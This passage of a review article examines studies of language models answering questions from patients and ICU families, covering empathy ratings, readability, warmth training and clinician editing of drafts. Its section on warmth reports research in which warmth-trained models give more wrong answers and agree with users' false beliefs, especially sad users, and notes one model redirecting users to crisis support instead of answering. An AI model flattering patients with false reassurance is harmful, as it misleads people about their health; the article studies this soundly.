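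Health professionals gave an estimated 85% of the revised answers at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, compared with about 42% of GPT-5's answers and 43% of those written by physicians working alone. The answers from GPT-5 and from the physicians clearly could have been more empathetic.

#### How much did the raters agree?

Individual raters often disagreed about the same answer. Kokita and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers:

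intraclass correlation = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Agreement among raters was 0.28 for empathy in both groups and 0.12 for medical validity. So about 28% of the variation in empathy ratings came from differences between the answers. The rest came from raters' strictness, their preferences, and chance.

Averages are much steadier than single ratings. If r is the intraclass correlation, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

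reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For empathy, this gives about 0.92 for the 30 health professionals and 0.85 for the 15 lay raters. The disagreement therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the revised answers scored higher on average. But a hospital sends an answer to one family, and that family may find it cold or presumptuous even if most raters find it kind.

#### Length doesn't explain the ratings

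GPT-5 wrote the shortest answers, with a median of 234 Japanese characters, compared with 336 for the physicians' answers and 499 for the revised ones. Longer replies often get higher empathy ratings, so GPT-5 might have been at a disadvantage, and the revised answers might have won only because they were longer.

Kokita and colleagues checked this by adding character count to their analysis. The differences between the three kinds of answer barely changed, and length was not associated with any of the ratings. This suggests that extra words by themselves didn't impress these raters, though the check can't rule out effects from other differences that often come with length, such as more detail about the patient.

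#### The draft or the second round of writing?

The study's design can't show that physicians write better with a model's help, because the revised answers had two advantages over the physicians' own. They began with a GPT-5 draft and went through a second round of writing. Almost any text improves when someone else reads it critically, so a physician revising another physician's draft might have done just as well.

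Kokita and colleagues did not include a fourth set of answers, in which one physician revised another's draft. If those answers had also scored about 4.2 for empathy, revision would explain the score. If they had scored 3.5, the GPT-5 draft would probably explain some of the difference.

The physicians' revised answers were about twice as long as GPT-5's unedited answers, which came from the same prompt as the drafts. This suggests that the physicians did more than polish the drafts, and much of what the raters liked may have been the physicians' own writing. This is a guess, because Kokita and colleagues didn't analyze the revisions or record how long they took.

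Chance differences between the writers could also have affected the results. Seven intensive care physicians helped produce the answers, but one only entered the prompts into GPT-5. For each patient, one physician wrote alone and another revised, which leaves about three people in each role. Kokita and colleagues assigned the roles at random, but with so few people, the better writers could easily have ended up among the revisers. The raters also saw the three answers side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences between them.

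### Parents with questions about their own child

In both of those studies, people rated answers about somebody else's relative. In *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding* (Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues, 2026), 14 parents asked a chatbot about their own child, who was in intensive care at a children's hospital in Houston. The researchers gave the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o, the child's latest notes, test results and medications. Each parent then had ten minutes alone with it.

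The same team had begun with three invented patients, as Healio's *ChatGPT may help physicians answer questions from parents* (2024) reports. They gave GPT-4 each case with eight questions a parent might ask, and six physicians rated its answers. The median empathy rating was 5 out of 6, but no parents took part.

The parents in the later study were very satisfied. Their median rating for the value of the conversation was 5 out of 6. When asked how likely they were to recommend the chatbot, eight of the 14 answered 9 or 10 out of 10, and nobody answered below 7. They also gave a thumbs-up to 44 of the 46 replies with saved ratings, but the software had deleted many other ratings before the researchers could save them. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether ten minutes with a nurse would have pleased the parents just as much.

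Physicians judged 99.3% of the chatbot's 1,225 sentences accurate. They found eight minor errors, slightly more than one for every two parents, and none likely to confuse or harm anyone. But the study included only 14 conversations, so a more serious error could occur in up to about 19% of conversations and still not appear in it.

The sentence count also gives an idea of depth. The chatbot wrote an average of 88 sentences to each parent in ten minutes. Parents typically asked six questions, so a typical answer ran to about 15 sentences. One of the communication teachers interviewed by Egenberg and colleagues recommended letting the patient speak after about three sentences. These parents rated the replies easy to understand and could reread them, but 15 sentences is a lot to absorb if the answer is that a child may not recover.

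About 17% of the questions were about prognosis, and 45% were about treatment. The prognosis questions matter most here, but Hunter and colleagues don't report separately how the chatbot answered them or how parents rated those answers. At roughly six questions per parent, there were probably only about 15 prognosis questions. The study shows that parents will ask a model about their child's chances, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's tone suited its answers, because nobody rated its empathy.

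The staff were less comfortable with the chatbot than the parents were. After reading the transcripts, nurses and physicians both gave its quality a median rating of 5 out of 6. For comfort with parents using it at the bedside, physicians gave a median of 5 and nurses 4, a statistically significant difference. Hunter and colleagues don't explain this difference. Nurses may have been less comfortable because they spend more time at the bedside and would have to deal with a parent whom the chatbot had upset or wrongly reassured.

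### Are the answers plain enough?

Clinicians are supposed to use simpler language when the stakes rise, but there is little sign that models do this for families. Al Barajraji, Barrit and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Information for Relatives of Patients with Malignant Middle Cerebral Artery Infarction*, asked GPT-4o 25 questions about emergency brain surgery after a severe stroke. Some questions were about the patient's chances of survival, whether the patient would recognize their relatives, and the ethics of withdrawing life support. The answers had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 15.9, close to the end of a college degree.

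The four specialists rated these answers 4.5 out of 5 for clarity. Their rating is weak evidence of how the answers would read to a frightened spouse, because a neurosurgeon can easily find a college-level explanation of brain surgery clear. Al Barajraji and colleagues acknowledge that relatives would have been the best judges.

Asking for plain language helps only partly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o mini to summarize the notes of children in cardiac intensive care at a sixth- to eighth-grade level, but the summaries came out at grade 10.6. Parents of children with heart disease still found them easy to read, and rated their helpfulness at about 3.3 out of 4, compared with 3.0 from cardiologists. The summaries were about other people's children, though, which the researchers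 note removed the emotional connection. Parents may find a summary about their own child harder to read.

Researchers have studied this even less in newer models. In *Can Large Language Models Support Family Communication in the Intensive Care Unit?*, Yıldırım, Demiray and colleagues (2026) put 25 common family questions to five models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Four models scored similarly high on accuracy, and Grok-4 scored significantly lower. The two specialists who rated the answers didn't assess tone or readability. No published study appears to have tested the models current in late 2026 on questions from families of intensive care patients.

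### Does the model's lead shrink when a relative may die?

In the Dongguan study, DeepSeek clearly outperformed a clinician on general questions about intensive care. In the Sapporo study, GPT-5 roughly tied with physicians on questions about dying patients. These results would fit models losing their advantage on the gravest questions, but the studies also differed in almost every other way, so something else could explain the gap.

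| | Dongguan | Sapporo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 routine | 15 end-of-life |
| Model | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5 |
| Language | Chinese | Japanese |
| Human writers | One clinician | Several intensive care specialists |
| Raters of tone | Physicians and trained actors | Physicians, nurses and lay people |
| Model's answers | Often longer than the clinician's | Shorter than the physicians' |
| Result | Model ahead | Roughly a tie |

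Any of these differences could explain the result. The Sapporo physicians may have been better writers than the clinician in Dongguan. GPT-5's tone may have been less warm than DeepSeek's. Kokita and colleagues collected its answers in the first half of August 2025, and OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer later that year after users complained. Readers in China and Japan may also expect different things from a doctor. The idea that models lose their lead as the stakes rise is therefore a hypothesis that these two studies give reason to test.

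Even if the lead did shrink, this wouldn't prove that the model had a fixed style. The model's lead is its empathy rating minus the clinicians' rating, so the change in its lead between routine and end-of-life questions is:

change in lead = model's adjustment − clinicians' adjustment

Suppose a model scores 4.0 on routine questions and 4.2 on end-of-life ones, while clinicians score 3.2 and 4.2. The model's lead falls from 0.8 points to zero because the clinicians adjusted more, even though the model also became slightly warmer. This could happen if clinicians write curtly about fasting rules and carefully about death. The model could also lose its lead because its answers got worse on end-of-life questions. To tell these cases apart, researchers need scores for the model and the clinicians on both kinds of question, and neither study has them.

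*Enhancing Neonatal Intensive Care Unit (NICU) Paternal Satisfaction* (Joshi, Shubham and colleagues, 2025) hints at the opposite pattern. The study included 180 fathers of newborns in intensive care in northern India. All of them had the usual talk with a specialist, and half could then ask further questions. An assistant typed these questions into GPT-4o, and a clinician checked the answers and gave them aloud. The median satisfaction score was 41 out of 50 for fathers who could ask further questions and 35 for the others. Joshi and colleagues report a marked improvement even among fathers of critically ill babies, whose scores came close to those of fathers with stable babies.

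If that were right, help from a model might matter more when the stakes are higher. But Joshi and colleagues give no separate figures for the critically ill babies, and only two babies in the AI group were born before about 29 weeks, compared with six in the other group. Some of the published statistics are impossible, such as a standard deviation of 3 points in the usual-care group when the middle half of the scores spans 15. The fathers in the AI group also had extra time for questions, and they heard the answers from a clinician without knowing that AI was involved. Their satisfaction is therefore very weak evidence about the model's own tone.

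### A study that would test the idea

A proper test would keep everything the same except the stakes. Researchers could invent 20 patients and write two versions of each, one recovering and one dying. The family would ask the same question in both, such as "How is my father doing today?" or "Should my sister fly home?" A model that adjusts well should, like a clinician, answer very differently depending on the patient's condition.

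At least ten intensive care clinicians and several current models would answer both versions under the same word limit. The models would answer once without instructions about style, to show their default, and once with the request for empathy that the clinicians received. Some clinicians would revise a model's draft and others a colleague's, which would settle the question the Sapporo study left open.

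The raters should be people who could face this situation themselves. Oppenheim and colleagues recruited relatives of people with severe lung disease. These relatives may well have to make such decisions one day, but they weren't in a crisis when they took part. Each relative would read only one answer, so nobody could compare the writers.

The main result would be the change in the model's lead between recovering and dying patients. With four groups of ratings (model or clinician, recovering or dying), a rough formula for the number of relatives in each group is:

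relatives per group = (2.8 × 2 × standard deviation ÷ change to detect)²

The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual significance level. If empathy ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the researchers want to detect a change of half a point, they need about 125 relatives per group, or 500 in all. Li and colleagues recruited 600. The researchers would actually need more than 500, because ratings of the same answer aren't independent and each extra condition, such as the revised drafts, would need its own readers.

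Empathy ratings alone wouldn't be enough. Everyone who writes an answer should receive the same estimate of the patient's chance of survival, say 10% for a dying patient, and relatives should then say what chance they think the writer had in mind. The researchers could calculate misunderstanding as Vick and colleagues did. An answer that scored 4.5 for empathy would still fail the family if it left them thinking the patient had an even chance of survival.

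Studies in real intensive care units may add some evidence, but they have other aims. Rush's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Written Communication for Families of Intensive Care Unit Patients* is the registration for a completed trial of written daily updates, and Erasmus Medical Center's *Using AI to Enhance Family Communication in Intensive Care* describes a smaller Dutch study of GPT-4 summaries of family conversations. Neither appears to have published results. Hunter and colleagues plan a randomized trial with about 135 parents. Its main outcome will be how likely parents are to recommend the chatbot, which they might well do even if it had made them too hopeful.

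## Can prompts, training or clinician editing change the style?

Hospitals and developers can change a model's default style by prompting it, training it further, or having a clinician edit its drafts, as physicians did in the Sapporo study. Prompting is the cheapest method, and further training may make a model less accurate.

### Prompting and rewriting

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, tested prompts on two sets of about 50 questions. One set came from US National Institutes of Health (NIH) websites, whose expert-written explanations served as the physicians' answers. The other came from an online service where doctors had replied to real patients. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mixtral and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 answered the questions under two prompts and rewrote the physicians' answers under a third.

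The researchers used software to measure tone, reading level and meaning. A sentiment classifier sorted each answer into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. To compare meanings, another program turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the list for the model's answer and b is the list for the physician's. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The measure captures the general subject well, but it can miss a wrong dose.

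On the NIH questions, the classifier labeled 22 of Mixtral's answers (43%) and 23 of Med-PaLM's (45%) very negative, compared with 19 of the physicians' (37%), out of 51 answers each. That is a gap of only three or four answers, and as with PALL-AI, the classifier may have scored grim subject matter as negative tone. The gap was wider on the patients' own questions, where 28% of GPT-5's answers were very negative, compared with 6% of the doctors'.

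GPT-5 also wrote at a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 17 on both sets, while the physicians wrote at about 12. But neither result shows GPT-5's default style, because the researchers used a base prompt that instructed every model to write in the third person and in a formal, scientific tone.

Their "empathy prompt" is misleadingly named, because it asked for simple words, short sentences and a low Flesch-Kincaid score but did not mention feelings. With this prompt, the grade level of GPT-5's answers fell by 6.87, to 10.0, on the NIH questions and by about 4.5, to 13.1, on the patients' questions. GPT-5 can evidently write much more plainly on request, but part of the drop is due to the comparison prompt having asked for formal prose.

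Rewriting a physician's answer gave the closest match in meaning, with similarity scores as high as 0.93, compared with roughly 0.8 for most answers written from scratch. We would expect this, since the model was given the physician's answer. Patients and medical professionals then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The table shows GPT-5's results on the patients' questions.

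| | Physician | GPT-5, formal prompt | GPT-5, "empathy" prompt | GPT-5 rewriting the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.5 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Emotional tone (patients) | 4.65 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.96 |
| Trust (patients) | 4.60 | 4.70 | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| Clinical accuracy (experts) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Patients liked and trusted the rewritten answers most, while the experts rated them least accurate. The expert scores rest on very few ratings, though, so they are weak evidence of a serious problem. The accuracy score for the rewrites has a standard deviation of 2.83, which is possible on a five-point scale only with two ratings, a 1 and a 5. One expert apparently found the rewrites fully accurate and the other found them badly wrong.

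The patients' preference was much stronger on the NIH texts, where they rated the originals 2.3 for emotional tone and GPT-5's rewrites 4.2. Website articles aren't addressed to anyone in particular, so they leave a lot of room for improvement, whereas doctors who had written to an actual patient already scored 4.65.

Prompts have also had mixed results with upset patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 answered 50 real messages that were negative in tone. Its replies were about three times as long as the clinicians' and could have escalated emotional conversations. Better prompts solved some of these problems but not all.

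### Training a model to comfort patients

Further training changes the model itself, so the new style persists without a prompt. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) wanted a model that would both soothe and inform patients. They started with more than 100,000 exchanges from a website where doctors often answer briefly and without much feeling. They had Llama 3.1 rewrite the doctor's reply in about 60,000 of these to sound empathetic.

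For about 50,000 others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping its information.

Tsai and Chen used the rewritten exchanges to train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the soothing replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, making the soothing reply more likely and the doctor's original less likely. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses the same replies, each labeled good or bad individually.

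They tested the two aims separately, on questions that GPT-4o mini had also made emotional. A model specialized in emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring each reply was. To test knowledge, they measured how many words the reply shared with the doctor's original answer. The table shows the versions trained only on the emotional questions.

| | Average comfort score | Word overlap with the doctor (BLEU-1) |
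|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Original model with a prompt | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |

A prompt alone achieved 0.10 of the 0.13-point gain in comfort, so training added little to comfort. Training did roughly double the word overlap, which Tsai and Chen take as evidence that the model delivers medical knowledge better. But a reply can share many words with a good answer and still be wrong, and the overlap may have risen partly because training taught the model the typical length and phrasing of these doctors' answers.

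The sample replies are less encouraging than the scores. One patient was terrified of having caught HIV after a condom broke, despite several negative tests over the following three months. The supervised version replied that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV", which makes no sense, and the DPO version offered to prescribe antiretroviral drugs. None of the three versions mentioned the negative tests, which were the most reassuring fact in the message.

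Another patient had burning pain in the feet and feared it would end their working life. The supervised version said the cause might be a nerve problem and suggested seeing a neurologist and having a scan. The DPO version promised support "every step of the way" but named no possible cause. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that DPO's emphasis on comfort sometimes made responses less informative. A larger model would probably make fewer medical mistakes, but it could still learn to favor comfort over information if trained on the same preference pairs.

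### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute examined whether warmth itself makes a model less accurate. They released their results in 2025 and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026. They used GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer in 1,617 conversations with people, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama.

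The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions for the rewriting. They asked GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, but also required it to preserve every factual detail. The training was therefore meant to change only the models' manner.

The warm models nonetheless gave more wrong answers on all four tests. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question, in which the user expressed a feeling, said how much was at stake, or stated a false belief.

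| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Telling a warm model that the answer mattered did not change the gap, but telling it that the user was sad widened the gap by 60%. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models answer that it's a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes bring relief.

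These errors matter most when the truth is unwelcome. A model can be both warm and accurate when a patient asks when a refill will be ready, because the answer won't hurt. But suppose a patient writes, "I've been so low, but I think this scan means the chemo is working", and the scan shows that the tumor has grown. Agreeing would feel kinder than correcting the patient, but it would be false. The SPIKES protocol makes such moments more likely because it has the clinician ask what the patient already believes. A warm model that followed it would be prompting patients to express sadness together with a mistaken belief, the combination it handles worst.

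That is an extrapolation, since Ibrahim and colleagues tested exam questions, trivia and conspiracy theories, not bad news. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* provides some medical evidence for it. In replies to patients, higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

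When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, they found smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy than when they trained models to be warm. Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points when users stated a false belief.

#### Is warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether that, rather than warmth, had caused the extra errors. They trained three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that further training alone didn't cause the errors. Response length didn't explain them either.

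Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The table gives the percentage of medical exam questions each model answered correctly.

| | Before training | Trained, tone unchanged | Trained, warm |
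|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Warmth changed accuracy by one point at most. Nearly all the loss came from training on casual conversations that had little in common with the exam. When Shi and colleagues used training examples closer to the test questions, the models lost much less accuracy, even with warm replies.

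The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on their three largest types of model, while Shi and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Retraining may damage small models so easily that the general decline in performance hides any effect of warmth. Running the unchanged-tone comparison on a large model would settle much of the disagreement, but nobody has done this yet. For now, the claim that warmth always reduces accuracy looks too strong, but a developer who makes a medical model warmer has good reason to test it again with sad and mistaken users.

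Shi and colleagues also found that emotional wording can make an ordinary model's answers worse. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. However, the same kind of wording improved every model they tried on a test of honesty, so emotion doesn't simply make models tell people what they want to hear.

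### What clinicians do with drafted replies

The model's tone and errors matter less if a clinician checks every reply and corrects them. Many hospitals have tried this with patient-portal messages. The model drafts a reply inside the electronic record, and the clinician edits it or writes a new one.

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of such drafts, mostly by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In three live pilots, clinicians used 12% to 20% of drafts on average. Use later rose to 36% at one of the hospitals, where clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. More than 90% of the nurses in one pilot thought the drafts improved efficiency, empathy and tone, but some physicians in another found them too nice.

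The drafts rarely saved time. In a pilot with primary care physicians, access to drafts increased reading time, did not change reply time and made replies longer. Clinicians in another pilot also saved no time, but they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, tracked 919 replies at a Dutch hospital in 2024. Physicians started from GPT-4's draft 58% of the time. But after editing, more than half of those replies had almost nothing in common with the draft, so only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of it. These replies had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies written from scratch, and took about as long (153 seconds compared with 157). Physicians spent less time writing but more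 time reading.

In the one exchange that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues published, the physician made GPT-4's draft warmer, contrary to the usual picture of models as warmer than doctors. A patient with a stomach virus had asked when to send in a sample. GPT-4's draft gave only the facts. The physician added "How annoying that you have had stomach flu" and ended with "Get well soon!"

Oncologists at the hospital started from a draft in only 21% of their 70 replies, the lowest rate of any specialty with enough messages to compare. The drafts may have had the wrong tone, since cancer messages probably have higher emotional stakes than most. It is just as possible that the drafts lacked facts from the patient's record, and the researchers didn't ask why oncologists used so few of them.

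#### How much editing does a draft need?

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated this by comparing drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. They used two measures:

precision = matching content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matching content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

Three small open models, given minimal instructions, averaged 0.07 for precision and 0.26 for recall, meaning that clinicians would have to delete 93% of a draft and write 74% of their intended reply themselves. After training on 144,000 real clinician replies, the models scored 0.15 for precision and 0.16 for recall. Their drafts contained less unneeded material but also less of what the clinicians wanted to say. The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information, a weakness that also appeared in the HELP-Med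 conversations.

These figures overstate the editing needed, because clinicians often accept replies they wouldn't have written. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic how much editing they thought each draft needed. The drafts answered 51 messages from radiation oncology patients. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the patient's full records, while the drafting tool built into the hospital's Epic software had only selected information.

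| | Epic's tool | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing needed (1–4) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts by GPT-4.1 and Gemini needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The widest gaps were in completeness and empathy. A model given a patient's treatment history can respond to that person's situation, so better access to records may improve tone as well as content. However, the systems also differed in their models and prompts, and no patient rated the drafts.

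All three systems got lower ratings on messages that the clinicians considered harder to answer. Difficulty isn't the same as emotional stakes, since a question about drug interactions can be hard without being frightening.

#### Clinicians mostly correct the facts

Clinicians seem to keep much of the model's tone when they edit. In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries and changed the substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found a similar pattern in notes from 200 visits. Edits to orders, such as lab tests, were the most common (40.0%), and edits to language style were rare (7.2%). Tone mattered less in those notes, though, because they were records rather than letters to patients.

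This focus on facts is sensible. The review by Hu and colleagues also covers a simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death. But the six oncologists' replies became more alike when they worked from drafts. An editor who fixes the facts and keeps the phrasing will pass the model's default style on to the patient.

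### A warmer style or a more responsive one

Most of these methods aim to make a model warmer or plainer in every reply, which raises its average warmth but may not make it adjust to the emotional stakes. Tsai and Chen, for example, made the doctors' replies in their training data empathetic even for routine questions, so the data contained no examples of appropriately matter-of-fact replies.

Rewriting may have a similar effect. Barone and colleagues used a second classifier to find the main emotion in each answer. On the patients' questions, it was "caring" in 33% of the doctors' answers and 92% of Mixtral's rewrites of them. The researchers chose the 50 questions to include ten at each of five levels of medical urgency. If 46 of the rewrites were mainly caring, this measure of tone can hardly have varied with urgency. The researchers left a full comparison by urgency to future work and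 predicted that models would do worse on the most critical questions.

Shi and colleagues came closest to producing a style that changes with the situation. In one prompt, they told models to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. GPT-4o mini then kept its accuracy on factual questions, whereas a prompt to be warm everywhere cut its score on a trivia test from 73% to 62%. But models sometimes took the conditional prompt's warning against unnecessary warmth too far and were not supportive enough when answering mental health questions.

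The same researchers trained models to use a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for users with mistaken opinions, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. Because tone depended on the subject, every medical question in the training data got the professional tone, and the models had no examples of answering a refill request in one tone and a question about a relapse in another.

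Clinicians can judge the stakes of each message, so editing is the most natural way to get a suitable tone. But the Sapporo study had no low-stakes questions, and the studies of portal messages didn't sort edits by how serious the message was.

None of the three methods has been shown to make tone or depth follow the emotional stakes of a clinical conversation. A conditional prompt is the best candidate to test next because it needs no retraining. Researchers could give a current model an instruction such as "answer routine requests briefly, and slow down when the news is serious", and compare how it responds to a refill request and a relapse with and without the instruction.
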